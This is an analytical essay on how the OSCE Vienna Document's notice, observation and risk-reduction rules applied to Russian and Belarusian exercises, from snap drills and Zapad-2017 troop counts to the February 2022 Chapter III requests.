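NATO objected to the pattern more than to any single exercise. On 17 March 2015, Lungescu said that Russia's snap exercises "run counter to the spirit of the Vienna Document" and recalled that Russia had taken Crimea under cover of one. NATO later accused Russia of deliberately avoiding the notice and observation requirements by routinely using an exemption. Its deputy secretary general, Alexander Vershbow, called the exemption a loophole but acknowledged that it allowed the exercises. According to *NATO*,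 an Associated Press report on his visit to Bucharest, he added that the allies had held no snap drills since the end of the Cold War and wanted stricter rules.

The Stockholm text partly supports the charge. Under it, states should hold as few notifiable activities as possible beyond those in their yearly calendars, and surprise exercises cannot be listed there in advance. A government that regularly holds snap exercises disregards this provision, at least when the exercises are large enough to be notifiable. But the text sets no maximum, and many of Russia's snap exercises were outside Europe or, by Russia's figures, too small to require notice.

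Russia's use of the exemption in February 2016 came closer to breaching the duty to give notice when an exercise starts. *Sudden Massive Snap Exercise and Mobilization of Russian Forces* reports that Russia announced neither the number of troops nor the duration. Shoigu ordered Antonov to inform foreign military attachés when the exercise was already under way. If the force was above the thresholds, a briefing without numbers or dates would not have met the requirement to notify every participating state in writing. Russia may have sent a fuller notice through diplomatic channels, so the public announcements do not prove a violation.

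Russian officials also blamed NATO for the tension. On the day the March 2015 exercise began, a deputy foreign minister, Alexey Meshkov, complained of a growing number of NATO drills near Russia's borders. This does not answer the complaint about notice, since the NATO exercises he meant were announced in advance and Russia's was not. The contrast had weakened by late 2020, when, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, both Western and Russian forces were increasingly holding snap exercises near borders.

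### The nuclear exercise of May 2026

On 19 May 2026 Russia began a three-day nuclear exercise without prior public notice. Defense News reported that it involved nearly 65,000 troops, more than 200 missile launchers, 140 aircraft, 73 surface ships and 13 submarines, eight of them strategic nuclear submarines. Russia had usually held its yearly strategic nuclear exercise in October. On 18 May Belarus had announced a parallel exercise, in which its units practised delivering and preparing nuclear munitions with Russian forces.

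Most of the 65,000 troops in this exercise did not count towards the Vienna Document's thresholds, which are all far lower. The thresholds are written for land forces, so they exclude the crews of strategic missiles, bombers and submarines. The Pacific Fleet, which also took part, is outside the zone where the document applies. Russia can therefore rehearse a nuclear strike without giving notice under the document, whether or not the crews have been warned.

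The exercise included army units from the Leningrad and Central Military Districts, and Russia would still have owed notice if those in Europe had reached 9,000 troops in the field under one command. It could have waited until 19 May to give that notice only if the troops had no advance warning of the exercise. Keeping an exercise from the public does not qualify it for this exemption, which depends on what the soldiers knew, and other governments can rarely establish that from outside.

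## How are large exercises kept below the thresholds on paper?

A government that plans and advertises an exercise for months cannot use the exemption for snap exercises. But it does not have to notify other states if the exercise has fewer than 9,000 troops, or invite them to observe if it has fewer than 13,000. From 2008 to 2017, Russia announced troop numbers below one of these thresholds for each of its main exercises in the west and south of the country. Western governments and analysts have often disbelieved those numbers.

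Suppose Northland has 16,000 people taking part in an exercise and does not want observers. It has three ways to report a smaller number:

- It can state too few troops, by claiming that there are 12,000. This is a false notice and breaks Northland's commitment.
- It can declare two exercises of 8,000, each under its own commander. This complies if the two commanders really act independently, but not if one headquarters directs both.
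- It can leave out people whom the rules do not count, such as 4,000 sailors, civilian officials and soldiers working from their barracks. This complies if the exclusions are correct.

In all three cases, Southland sees more activity than the notice describes. To call it cheating, Southland would need to know who was in the field and who commanded them.

### Russia's figures from 2008 to 2021

Russia holds one large exercise a year, rotating it among its military districts. Zapad ("west") takes place in the western district, usually with Belarus, and Kavkaz ("Caucasus") in the southern one. NATO published a list of the exercises' announced and estimated sizes in December 2017. *Zapad-2017* (2017), a two-part analysis by the military researcher Igor Sutyagin for the London defence institute RUSI, collects some of the totals that Russia gave later. The only later Russian figure for Zapad-2013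 in the table comes from *Next strategic military exercise due in 2017 in western Russia* (2016), by the state news agency TASS.

| Exercise | Announced size | Later Russian figure | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavkaz-2008 | 8,000 | 15,000, according to RUSI | NATO: 40,000 |
| Zapad-2009 | 11,900 | – | NATO: 13,000 |
| Zapad-2013 | 11,920 | "More than 10,000", according to TASS | NATO: 90,000 |
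| Kavkaz-2016 | 12,500 | 120,000, including civilians | NATO: 120,000 |
| Zapad-2017 | 12,700 | – | From 45,000 to nearly 100,000 (separate table below) |
| Zapad-2021 | 12,800 in Belarus, about 200,000 in all | – | – |

NATO also lists Kavkaz-2012 at 8,000 and gives no outside estimate for it.

The announced sizes look suspicious compared with those for exercises further east, where Russia had less reason to worry about the Vienna Document. It announced 100,000 troops for the eastern exercise of 2014 and 95,000 for the central one of 2015. NATO's article argues that Russia merely makes it appear that its army trains only for small wars in the west and south. The contrast is weaker for earlier years. Russia announced only 12,000 troops for its central exercise of 2011, and NATO's estimate is the same.

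Some outside estimates are also less independent than they look. NATO puts Kavkaz-2008 at 40,000 troops, which is also its estimate of the force that invaded Georgia on 7 August 2008, five days after the exercise ended. It may have inferred the size of the exercise from the size of the invasion. NATO's figure of 120,000 for Kavkaz-2016 matches the Russian General Staff's total.

The best evidence that Russia simply understated its troop numbers comes from Kavkaz-2008. Yuri Netkachev, a Russian general, told a newspaper at the time that the figures were "officially underestimated" to avoid inviting observers. The stated figure of 8,000 troops was also too low to require advance notice, whereas the 15,000 that later appeared in Russian sources would have required both notice and observers. But the larger number might include people who did not count towards the thresholds.

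Zapad-2021 was different because Russia openly announced its size. The Russian defence ministry gave a figure of about 200,000 participants in advance, while the Belarusian ministry announced 12,800 on its own territory. The dispute could therefore only be about how much of the exercise counted toward the thresholds. The total may itself be inflated, as Golts suspects other official figures are.

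### One exercise or several

According to RUSI, a standard Russian trick is to deny that different exercises belong to a single plan. RUSI gives the example of Osen-2009 ("autumn"), which Russia declared as three separate exercises: Zapad-2009, Ladoga-2009 and Kavkaz-2009.

Activities count as one exercise only if their forces are under a single operational command; a common plan is not enough. By that standard, Russia could divide Osen-2009 into three exercises if a different headquarters ran each part.

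NATO describes the yearly exercises as testing whether the chosen district can fight in its own direction, whether the other districts can mobilise to support it, and whether the General Staff can direct the whole operation. This description is more damaging to Russia's case, because if the General Staff was giving missions to forces in several districts, those forces had one commander in practice, regardless of the paperwork. In December 2014 Russia also gave its Northern Fleet a separate command, which, in NATO's view, made it easier to treat activity in the Arctic and activity further south as unrelated.

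Keir Giles, a British specialist on the Russian military, takes the argument further in a note to *Russia Hit Multiple Targets With Zapad-2017* (2018). Russia is proud that its National Defence Control Center allows it to command operations centrally, so strictly speaking, he writes, all its future exercises should be subject to the transparency rules. This reading is too broad. Many states have a national command post that could give orders to any unit, and they would have to add up unrelated training just because their own forces carried it out. The test makes sense only if it applies to the headquarters that actually directs the troops, and outsiders usually cannot establish which one that is.

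### Kavkaz-2016

Kavkaz-2016 ran from 5 to 10 September 2016 in southern Russia and Russian-annexed Crimea. On the opening day, the defence ministry announced about 12,500 troops (UNIAN, *Russia begins strategic exercise in Southern Military District*, 2016). RUSI writes that Russia later gave the true figure as 222,000, and considers this the most egregious case of false reporting.

The chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, gave a different total. He said on 9 September that more than 120,000 people, including staff of federal ministries and specialists from the Central Bank, had taken part "consecutively, at different periods" in the Southern, Central and Western Military Districts (TASS, 2016). He also said that no more than 12,500 troops were involved at any one time in the Southern district, and that this did not contradict the Vienna Document. RUSI does not say where the 222,000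 figure comes from, and Gerasimov's is safer to use.

His defence is partly sound. The duty to invite observers depends on how many troops are engaged at the same time, not on how many take part over a week, and central bankers do not count towards the total. A force of 12,500 that was completely replaced every day would involve 75,000 people in six days without ever reaching the threshold of 13,000. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Military Resists Proposed Budget Cuts, Prepares for Major Ground War* (2016) calls 12,500 a typical Russian disguise and 120,000 "the true number", but the two figures measure different things.

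Gerasimov's assurance covered only the Southern district. He said people had also taken part in the Central and Western districts, much of which lies in Europe, but did not say how many had taken part at once across all three. If 12,500 soldiers were in the field in the south and another 1,000 in the west at the same time under the same headquarters, Russia was obliged to invite observers.

Russia may have split the activity over time as well as by area. In TASS's *Southwestern 'strategic direction' remains Russian military’s priority* (2016), Gerasimov describes preparations that began with a snap readiness check in February, followed by two large command exercises in March and July, twelve logistics drills in August, and another snap check a week before the main exercise. The Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Kavkaz 2016* (2016) reports that this last check covered units in three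 military districts and the Northern Fleet, and that the rules did not require Russia to give notice of it. The army newspaper gave the size of the check as only about 4,000 regular soldiers, a number that the Jamestown Foundation's *Novel Developments in Russia’s Latest Snap Exercise* (2016) finds low.

A government can use a snap check to alert and move its forces, end it, and start a separate exercise of 12,500 troops a few days later. Each step may comply with the rules, even though neighbouring states see a build-up that lasts for weeks.

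### How many troops took part in Zapad-2017?

Russia and Belarus held Zapad-2017 from 14 to 20 September 2017. They announced 12,700 troops, with 10,200 in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia. The weapons they announced were also below the thresholds for observation. For example, they announced 250 tanks, against a threshold of 300, and 200 artillery pieces, against a threshold of 250.

Other governments expected far more. RUSI reports that the Polish General Staff predicted about 100,000 Russian troops, Lithuania 140,000 and Ukraine 240,000. After the exercise, NATO said that nearly 100,000 had taken part between the Arctic and eastern Ukraine (Nordwall, *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games*, 2017). The most detailed public count is the list of units that Sutyagin compiled from open sources and official Russian statements in RUSI's *Formations and Units involved in ‘Zapad-2017’ Russian-Belarussian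 strategic exercises* (2017).

| Troops | Who gave the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 12,700 | Russia and Belarus | 10,200 in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia |
| At least 14,900 | RUSI, before the exercise | The announced 10,200 in Belarus, and the full strength of the units thought to be exercising openly in Russia |
| About 23,000 | RUSI, after the exercise | Everyone in the officially announced areas |
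| About 45,000 | Michael Kofman, an American analyst cited by Giles | Activity in several military districts |
| About 48,000 | RUSI, after the exercise | Activity from Kaliningrad to Sakhalin, in the Pacific |
| 60,000–70,000 | Foreign analysts cited by NATO | About 12,000 in Belarus and the rest in Russia |
| Nearly 100,000 | NATO in October 2017, reported by Nordwall | Activity from the Arctic to eastern Ukraine |

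Sutyagin reached 14,900 by inferring troop numbers from the declared weapons. The weapons declared for Belarus roughly matched one Belarusian brigade and one Russian tank brigade with their support, about 10,000 men, so he accepted the official number there. He matched the 110 tanks, 200 armoured combat vehicles and 50 artillery pieces declared for Russia to a tank regiment of 1,950 men, a motorised-rifle regiment of 2,525 and a reconnaissance battalion of 236. That makes about 4,700 men in Russia instead of the official 2,500 and raises the total to 14,900, enough to require observers.

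The figure of 14,900 assumes that both regiments sent all their soldiers. Sutyagin's own list from after the exercise shows one battalion group of 550 from the tank regiment and one battalion of 530 from the other regiment, a total of 1,080 men instead of the 4,475 he had expected. The figure is therefore not a reliable count of who was there.

The later list is still hard to reconcile with Russia's announcement, because other units had joined them. At the training range near Luga, south of St Petersburg, Sutyagin also found an army headquarters, a battalion group of 1,000 from another brigade, paratroopers, missile and artillery units and about 750 supply troops. His figures for the three announced ranges in Russia add up to about 7,100, nearly three times the declared 2,500. His total of 23,000 for all the announced areas implies almost 13,000 in Russia, presumably because that total includes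 neighbouring sites and units whose strength he does not state.

Counting whole formations also inflated the forecasts. Before the exercise, RUSI expected 65,000 to 70,000 troops, partly because the commander of Russia's airborne forces had said that three of his divisions would take part. RUSI put these and a reconnaissance brigade at 19,000 to 20,000 men. But a division can take part by sending just a headquarters and a battalion. Afterwards, Sutyagin listed about 1,650 men from the three divisions at their main range, a battalion group of 450 elsewhere, an extra company in Kaliningrad and the divisional headquarters.

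The Russian defence ministry's request for 4,162 railway wagons for transport to and from Belarus misled analysts in a similar way. RUSI took it as evidence that an entire tank division of about 9,600 men was going, but later listed a battalion group and some artillery and reconnaissance units from that division. According to Giles, Belarus reported 10,175 troops on its territory on the second-to-last day, about 3,100 of them Russian. Even the estimate in NATO's article is only about 12,000 for Belarus, so nearly all of the dispute concerns activity in Russia.

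### How much of the gap comes from what is counted

RUSI's final total of 48,000 troops is about 35,000 more than the announced size. Roughly 25,000 of the additional troops were outside the areas that Russia and Belarus had set aside for Zapad, and the other 10,000 were inside.

Much of the activity outside could not have counted towards the thresholds. Sutyagin's list includes about 4,800 sailors on ships in the Baltic, Barents and Black Seas, whom the rules exclude, and some 3,800 troops in the Russian Far East, where the rules do not apply. It also includes up to 10,000 artillery troops spread over four provinces of western and central Russia. These troops were in Europe, but they count towards the total only if they had the same operational commander as the troops in Belarus.

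Russia's ambassador to NATO, Alexander Grushko, made this objection in October 2017, saying that NATO countries were "counting all the military activities that took place in the Russian Federation" as part of Zapad. Giles, who is no defender of Russia, sees the same problem. He writes that the tempting approach of calling everything in the same weeks part of Zapad would also turn many small, unrelated NATO exercises into one coordinated whole.

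NATO's spokesperson, Oana Lungescu, replied that the activities formed a single strategic exercise "in effect". Their timing and content partly support her. During Zapad the Northern Fleet simulated a missile attack by submarine, air defences practised protecting Moscow, and railway troops repaired track that an imaginary enemy had hit. The commander of the Russian army, General Oleg Salyukov, later told TASS that the exercise had taken place on many ranges and that Russia had "displayed only part" of it. This supports the view that Russia planned the activities together, but does not show that one headquarters commanded all the land forces.

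Grushko's objection does not cover the surplus of 10,000 in the announced areas. Whether that surplus obliged Russia and Belarus to invite observers depends on whether the two countries held one exercise or two:

| | Belarus alone | Russia alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the official figures | 10,200: notice | 2,500: no duty | 12,700: notice |
| On RUSI's count of the announced areas | 10,200: notice | About 12,800: notice | About 23,000: notice and observers |

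If there were two exercises, neither country had to invite observers even on RUSI's count, although Russia had to give notice. If there was only one, the combined total was well above the 13,000 threshold for observers. The two countries' conduct suggests there was one. They announced a joint total under a single name, and the troops practised forming a "joint regional group of forces", according to the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *Witness to ZAPAD* (2017). Yet Russia declined to give notice because, NATO reports, so few of the troops would exercise on its territory. That reason holds only if the Russian part was a separate exercise, since a state that hosts any part of a notifiable exercise has to give notice.

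A violation is therefore likely but not certain. Some of the 23,000 may have been airmen or others whom the rules exclude, and they may not all have been in the field on the same day. General Ben Hodges, who commanded the US Army in Europe, however, said soon afterwards that the exercise had broken the rules on observers. The evidence for a violation is the number of troops in the announced areas. The figure of 100,000 does not strengthen that evidence, and Russia could dispute it more easily.

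### Visitors instead of observers

Russia and Belarus showed foreigners parts of Zapad-2017. Belarus briefed NATO in advance and invited about 90 officials from neighbouring countries and international organisations. A smaller group of neighbours saw somewhat more. Russia brought military attachés to a visitors' day near St Petersburg.

Alex Tiersky attended the Belarusian programme for the U.S. Helsinki Commission. On the first day, Belarusian officers explained the scenario and the forces, said that the exercise threatened nobody and promised that all Russian troops would leave by 30 September. On the second day, the guests and the Belarusian president watched tanks, rocket launchers, drones and aircraft firing live ammunition at a training range an hour from Minsk.

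Tiersky found the programme valuable but thought it gave visitors little chance to judge the scale of the whole exercise. A firing display on the last day could not have shown them that the range near Luga held more soldiers than Russia had announced for the entire country. Observers under the Vienna Document would have stayed longer and seen more, and they might have noticed the discrepancy.

Russia had done much the same the year before. TASS's *Military attaches from 40 states gather in Crimea for active phase* (2016) reports that about 60 attachés attended one phase of Kavkaz-2016. NATO's article objects to Russia presenting such selective visits as equivalent to observation. The visits give other states some information, but the host decides who comes and what they see, as it did under the Final Act.

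### Did western fears mislead?

The worst predictions about Zapad-2017 did not come true, and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said in October that there was no sign Russia had left troops behind.

*Five Things to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise* (2017), from the London foreign affairs institute Chatham House, says western commentators were obsessed with numbers and stuck to a story of 100,000 servicemen. It says the exercise was smaller because it focused on command and on getting different forces to work together. Russia had already practised moving large numbers of troops in Zapad-2013. Chatham House concludes that the Kremlin could credibly claim the West had overreacted.

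Giles criticises Stoltenberg and the German defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, for quoting a figure of 100,000 before the exercise, and finds no visible evidence for it then or later. He also thinks analysts overlooked that Russia had gone to war after exercises in 2008 and 2014 because of political crises it regarded as immediate threats, and that there was no such crisis on its north-western border in 2017. By saying little about the size of the exercise, Russia let western media spread alarm, which made the exercise more intimidating. Ukraine's claim of 240,000 mainly damaged Ukraine's own credibility and its relations with Belarus.

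NATO's article replies that states should not have to estimate the size of one another's exercises. It argues that Russia withheld the information, then used the errors in other people's estimates to ridicule their concern. This is a fair complaint about who caused the uncertainty, but it does not excuse officials who repeated a number without explaining its source.

Armies reacted more calmly than politicians. According to Giles, the United States temporarily sent a few more troops and defensive weapons to the Baltic states, but NATO did not raise the readiness of its battle groups there. The Estonian armed forces reportedly advised largely ignoring the exercise. Giles calls the Vienna Document worthless without trust and an intention to comply. The dispute over Zapad-2017 supports a narrower criticism. Russia had announced similar numbers so often that its neighbours no longer found them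 informative, so the announcement reassured hardly anyone.

### Other states, and Russia's charges against NATO

Azerbaijan, like Russia, has publicly announced exercise totals that exceed what it reports under the Vienna Document. In March 2019 its defence ministry advertised an exercise with up to 10,000 personnel and up to 300 rocket and artillery systems, both above the levels that require notice. Azerbaijan gave no notice of this exercise or of another of similar size in September. When the United States complained, Azerbaijan answered that its public announcements included people and equipment outside the document's scope, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2020).

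The American finding did not depend on disproving this, because a 2012 decision requires a state with no exercise above the thresholds to give notice of at least one smaller exercise each year, and Azerbaijan had notified none. The rule makes undercounting less useful, since a government that insists all its exercises are small must still announce one.

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the Information and Press Department on the US Report* (2019) objects that Washington's yearly report omits the problems that "some NATO countries" themselves have in fulfilling their obligations. It names no country, exercise or number of troops, so the claim cannot be checked against any notice.

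The suspicion has some basis, because American practice allows the same kinds of exclusion, such as leaving out soldiers who support an exercise from their barracks. The advertised total for an American exercise in Europe could therefore be much larger than the number in its notice without breaking the rules as the United States interprets them.

Saber Guardian, an American-led exercise in 2017, is evidence against the claim that allies split large exercises on paper. Its hosts admitted observers and evidently did not report its 25,000 troops as several exercises of fewer than 13,000 each. This does not rule out splitting in other allied exercises before 2022, but to support a charge of systematic splitting, Russia would need to give at least one example and identify the notice, the units in the field and the headquarters that commanded them.

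## What happened when states invoked the Vienna Document before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine?

A state that sees troops gathering nearby can demand an explanation under Chapter III of the Vienna Document if it has received no notice to explain them or doubts the notice it has. This risk-reduction mechanism applies regardless of the inspection quota or the thresholds for exercises. In the fifteen days before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Baltic states used it to question Belarus, and Ukraine used it to question Russia. Belarus gave a partial answer, and Russia replied that it had nothing to explain.

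### The procedure

Chapter III commits states to "consult and co-operate with each other about any unusual and unscheduled activities" of their forces outside their normal peacetime locations, as quoted in the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016). The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Baltic countries request Belarus to provide additional explanations regarding Union Resolve-2022* (2022) adds that the activity must be militarily significant and that another state must have expressed a security concern about it. Neither condition sets a minimum number of troops, so a state may have to explain a force of 8,000 that it did not have to give notice of.

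The procedure has four steps:

1. The worried state sends its questions over the OSCE's communications network.
2. The other state has 48 hours to reply. It must answer the questions and add whatever else would explain the activity and dispel the concern.
3. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the worried state can ask for a meeting under paragraph 16.2. The country chairing the OSCE convenes it, and other concerned states may attend.
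4. Either state can then call for a meeting of all participating states under paragraph 16.3. The Forum for Security Co-operation sits together with the Permanent Council, the OSCE's regular assembly of ambassadors. They assess the situation and recommend ways to stabilise it and halt the activity.

Under paragraph 18, the questioned state can also host a visit to the area, but other states can only urge it to do so.

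In the journal of the OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), Estonia's delegation called the joint meeting the final step in the procedure. The procedure sets no penalty for a state that gives a false or empty answer, or doesn't answer at all. Both bodies in the joint meeting decide by consensus, so the state under question can also block any joint recommendation. The other delegations can still make their own recommendations and attach them to the record.

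In the earlier example, if Southland sent Northland its questions about the 12,000 troops on a Monday morning, Northland would have to reply by Wednesday morning. If Northland answered that this was routine training, Southland could take the matter to a meeting of all participating states, but it could not make Northland attend. For both requests in February 2022, the joint meeting took place exactly seven days after the first message.

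### Earlier uses

The Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022) says that states used the mechanism several times in 1991, once in 1999, three times in 2008 during the conflict between Georgia and Russia, and several times in 2014. The delegation also mentions 2017 and 2021. It concludes that none of these efforts succeeded and that the accusations worsened tensions.

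Belarus itself made such a request in 1999, when it questioned several states about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. It says that some governments ignored its requests and that it never got the information it needed. This is only Belarus's account, but if it is accurate, Western governments had also left such questions unanswered.

In 2014, states invoked the Vienna Document over Russia's seizure of Crimea and the fighting that followed in eastern Ukraine. The OSCE's *55th Joint Meeting of the Forum for Security Cooperation* and *56th Joint Meeting of the Forum for Security Cooperation* were both held under paragraph 16.3. Both appear to date from that year, which would mean that states went through the whole procedure more than once. Even so, OSCE military assessment personnel could not enter Crimea, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange*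 (2023). A visit needs the consent of whoever controls the territory, and Ukraine no longer controlled Crimea.

### From spring 2021 to Union Resolve

Ukraine invoked Chapter III again in April 2021, during a build-up of more than 100,000 Russian troops. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia refused to respond and said it had no obligation to. The Forum and the Permanent Council met jointly on 14 April, and the EU's members drew up recommendations. Ukraine's ambassador in Vienna, Yevhenii Tsymbaliuk, later said that Russia had followed none of them (Ukrinform's *Russia demonstrates total disregard for OSCE principles*).

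In the same year, however, Russia accepted a Swiss inspection in the provinces of Voronezh and Belgorod, which both border Ukraine. Ukraine's questions covered the whole deployment and its purpose, so a truthful answer would have disclosed far more than any inspection.

Russia then announced a withdrawal, and many of the troops went home. But Ukraine told the other states that Russia had left military equipment at various places near the border, according to the OSCE journal *85e séance commune (spéciale) du Conseil permanent* (2022). This made a second build-up easier to conceal, because soldiers can return to stored tanks within days by passenger train or aircraft, without the slow trainloads of armour that usually reveal an army's movements.

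In September 2021 Russia and Belarus held Zapad-2021, with about 200,000 participants by Russia's count. Ukraine said afterwards that Russia had also left behind most of the weapons from this exercise, along with their supply bases. Ukraine may have been describing the same equipment that was left in April, because its delegation dated Russia's promise to remove the weapons to the spring of 2021 and placed the exercise near Ukraine's eastern border.

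By early November, officials were arguing in public about whether Russia would invade. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *International Security and Estonia 2022* (2022) listed Zapad and "escalation in the direction of Ukraine" among its main subjects of 2021. It described the situation at the start of 2022 as the sharpest confrontation with the West in decades.

In early 2022 the build-up spread to Belarus, which offers the shortest road to Kyiv. On 21 January a Belarusian general, Andrei Nekrashevich, said that almost all of his country's armed forces would take part in an exercise with Russian airborne troops and units from Russia's Eastern Military District. The exercise, Union Resolve 2022 (also translated as Allied Resolve), ran from 10 to 20 February and was not in the yearly calendar of planned exercises. According to Lithuania, the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko,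 said on 7 February that it could if necessary be directed against Ukraine and NATO.

Russia and Belarus maintained that the exercise was too small to require notice, for which the threshold is 9,000 troops. Russia's ambassador in Minsk, Boris Gryzlov, said that "thousands" of troops were involved, but that they did not exceed the Vienna Document's limit. *Russia Claims Its Military Drills Don't Violate the Vienna Document* (Suciu, 2022) contrasted this with reports of some 30,000 troops at five training ranges and four airfields. The United States also estimated that there were roughly 30,000 Russian troops in Belarus.

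### Two requests and two kinds of refusal

Lithuania sent the first request on 9 February on behalf of all three Baltic states, as Pozirk's *Baltic States request OSCE meeting with the delegation of Belarus* reports. Ukraine sent its own request two days later.

| | Baltic states to Belarus | Ukraine to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 9 February | 11 February |
| Substance of the reply | The exercise is below the thresholds | Russia is conducting no unusual activity |
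| Meeting under paragraph 16.2 | 14 February, with 36 states; Belarus attended | 15 February, with 44 states; Russia stayed away |
| Joint meeting under paragraph 16.3 | 16 February; Belarus attended, Russia stayed away | 18 February; Russia stayed away |

The Baltic states wanted to know how many troops and weapons were taking part, which units they belonged to, where they were and when the Russians would go home. Belarus had made two statements to the Forum, sent every participating state a message about the exercise on 8 February, briefed military attachés and accredited more than 150 journalists from 17 countries, all of which it described as voluntary. But it gave neither a total number of troops nor a date for the Russians' return, the two facts that would have helped most to distinguish an exercise from preparations for an invasion.

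General Nekrashevich's earlier remarks made Belarus's claim about the thresholds hard to believe. Belarus seems to have kept the number down partly by dividing up the activity. It told the Baltic states that some units from the Eastern Military District were carrying out tasks outside the exercise. These included what it called border defence near Ukraine, where it said its own forces could not reinforce the whole border.

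If those units had a separate commander, their troops would not count towards the exercise. The American delegation replied that Belarus had itself described the exercise and the activities around it as a single "complex event" under one operational command. The delegation also cited the separate duty to give notice of troops arriving from outside the zone of application, such as those from the Eastern Military District.

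Even if Belarus had counted correctly, Chapter III could still have applied, because it covers any unusual, unscheduled and militarily significant activity, regardless of the thresholds. Union Resolve was unscheduled, and Russian units from the Far East were plainly outside their normal peacetime locations. Belarus could dispute only whether their presence was militarily significant. At the joint meeting, the British delegation stressed that Lithuania had a right to ask about any such activity, and the Americans asked for the figures even if they were below the thresholds.

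Russia gave similar reasons in its reply but disclosed less. Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, said that Moscow could have left Ukraine's request unanswered because Ukraine had called Crimea "temporarily occupied" in it. According to Interfax's *Russia refused to attend OSCE Ukraine meeting*, Russia had nevertheless replied that no "extraordinary" activity was taking place near Ukraine's borders, so there was no reason to start the procedure. Ukrinform reported that Russia had ignored the request. Russia did reply, but it answered none of the questions.

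Embassy Life's *Response of the official representative of the Russian Foreign Ministry, Mikhail Zakharova* gives a fuller version of Zakharova's answer, which mentions a second official message on 14 February. In it, Russia repeated that it was conducting no significant activity on which it had to provide information. It also said that it would not attend the consultations or a joint meeting, and that it opposed any decisions there. Decisions required consensus, so the meetings could produce nothing binding. Konstantin Gavrilov, who led the Russian delegation on military security in Vienna, confirmed on 16 February that Russia would also miss the joint meeting on Belarus, according to Soyuz.by's *Russia will not take part in OSCE meeting on drills in Belarus*.

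Russia also countered that the truly unusual activity was Ukraine's, saying that Ukrainian forces had concentrated on the other side of the border and were shelling civilians in the Donbas almost daily. Chapter III would have let Russia demand an explanation of those troops, a procedure it knew from 2008, but Zakharova mentioned no such request in her statement.

### The numbers on 18 February

The joint meeting on Russia's forces took place on the morning of 18 February and lasted a little over two hours. Lehti (2023), in *Use and abuse of international law*, a paper for a research centre in Helsinki, quotes the estimate that the United States gave there. It can be compared with the other figures of those weeks:

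| Date of the figure | Who gave it | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | United States | About 100,000 | Personnel in and near Ukraine |
| 16 February | United States | Well over 150,000 | Troops along Ukraine's borders |
| 18 February | Ukraine | 126,500–150,000 | Troops near the border and in Crimea |
| 18 February | United States | 169,000–190,000 | Troops on the border, in Belarus and in Crimea, Russian internal security units, and Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine |

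According to the American figures, the force had nearly doubled in under three weeks. Part of the increase may come from a broader count, because the United States listed the categories in its latest estimate but did not say whether the January figure included them all. Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine had already been there for years. Ukraine's lower estimate is less open to this doubt, and it included more than 1,800 tanks, 4,800 armoured combat vehicles and 11 landing ships.

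All these estimates are far above the thresholds for notice. Even if Russia had divided the force on paper into separate activities to stay below them, it could hardly have shown that nothing unusual was happening.

Russia had also announced in the preceding days that some units had finished their exercises and were loading their equipment onto trains. Canada told the meeting that commercial satellite images showed the opposite, with more battalion groups still arriving. Ukraine recalled the similar announcement of April 2021 and said it did not believe this one. Inspectors could have checked the announcements under the Vienna Document, but by then Russia was no longer admitting any.

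### Inspections refused on grounds of Covid-19

Latvia had arranged to inspect the areas around Bryansk and Smolensk, near Russia's borders with Ukraine and Belarus, between 24 and 29 January. Russia declined on 21 January, citing the pandemic. Its defence ministry then announced on its website that four Latvian inspectors had arrived, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Russia’s Defence Ministry declines Latvian OSCE inspection and publishes false statements*. Both governments spoke about the inspection at the Forum on 26 January (OSCE, 2022). Early that year, Russia also announced that it would no longer host any inspections or evaluation visits, again citing the pandemic.

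Russia's conduct weakens its claim of *force majeure*, although a pandemic could plausibly qualify. Russia had accepted the Swiss inspectors during the pandemic in 2021, and its own officers had travelled to Latvia on similar missions in November and December, when Latvia had restrictions. It was also moving tens of thousands of soldiers across the country. Russia did not claim that its inspection quota had run out, which would have been implausible because the year was only three weeks old.

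Belarus had a somewhat better case for refusing inspections. It had suspended them early in the pandemic, as some other countries did, and did not resume them until after the invasion, according to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, so it did not introduce the restriction to protect Union Resolve. On 2 February Latvia asked to inspect under a separate agreement between the two countries, and Belarus refused on health grounds. It then invited Latvian and Lithuanian officers to watch the last days of the exercise, on a programme it controlled. The Latvian ministry reasonably called this "cherry picking", since visitors carry the same infection risk whether or not the host chooses what they see.

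The two neighbours accepted. On 19 February their inspectors watched troops at a range in the Brest region, the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence reported. Latvia also received Belarusian arms control experts after Belarus had turned down Latvia's own request, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Arms control experts of Belarusian Defence Ministry pay visit to Latvia*. Five days after the visit to Brest, Russian forces invaded Ukraine from several directions, including from Belarus.

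### Did the refusals tell anyone anything?

The mechanism failed to explain or stop the build-up, and the states that used it had not expected much more. On 11 February Alex Tiersky of the U.S. Helsinki Commission, who had attended the visitors' programme at Zapad-2017, told Defense News that he would be extremely surprised if Moscow or Minsk met the letter or spirit of their commitments. He thought Moscow wanted to keep others guessing to gain an advantage in negotiations or on the battlefield.

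Tiersky still considered the requests worthwhile because they showed that other states were trying every diplomatic tool. He also expected the replies to show that Russia was being dishonest when it claimed that others were escalating. By this narrower standard the procedure achieved something, since Russia had to state in writing, ten days before the invasion, that it was conducting no significant military activity, and then declined to defend that statement at a meeting attended by 44 governments. The European Union's *EU Statement on Unusual Military Activities of the Russian Federation* (2022) contrasted Russia's conduct with that of Belarus, which had at least engaged in a dialogue.

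It is harder to show that this record changed anything. The UN General Assembly condemned the invasion by an overwhelming majority on 2 March, but states could have voted that way because of the invasion alone.

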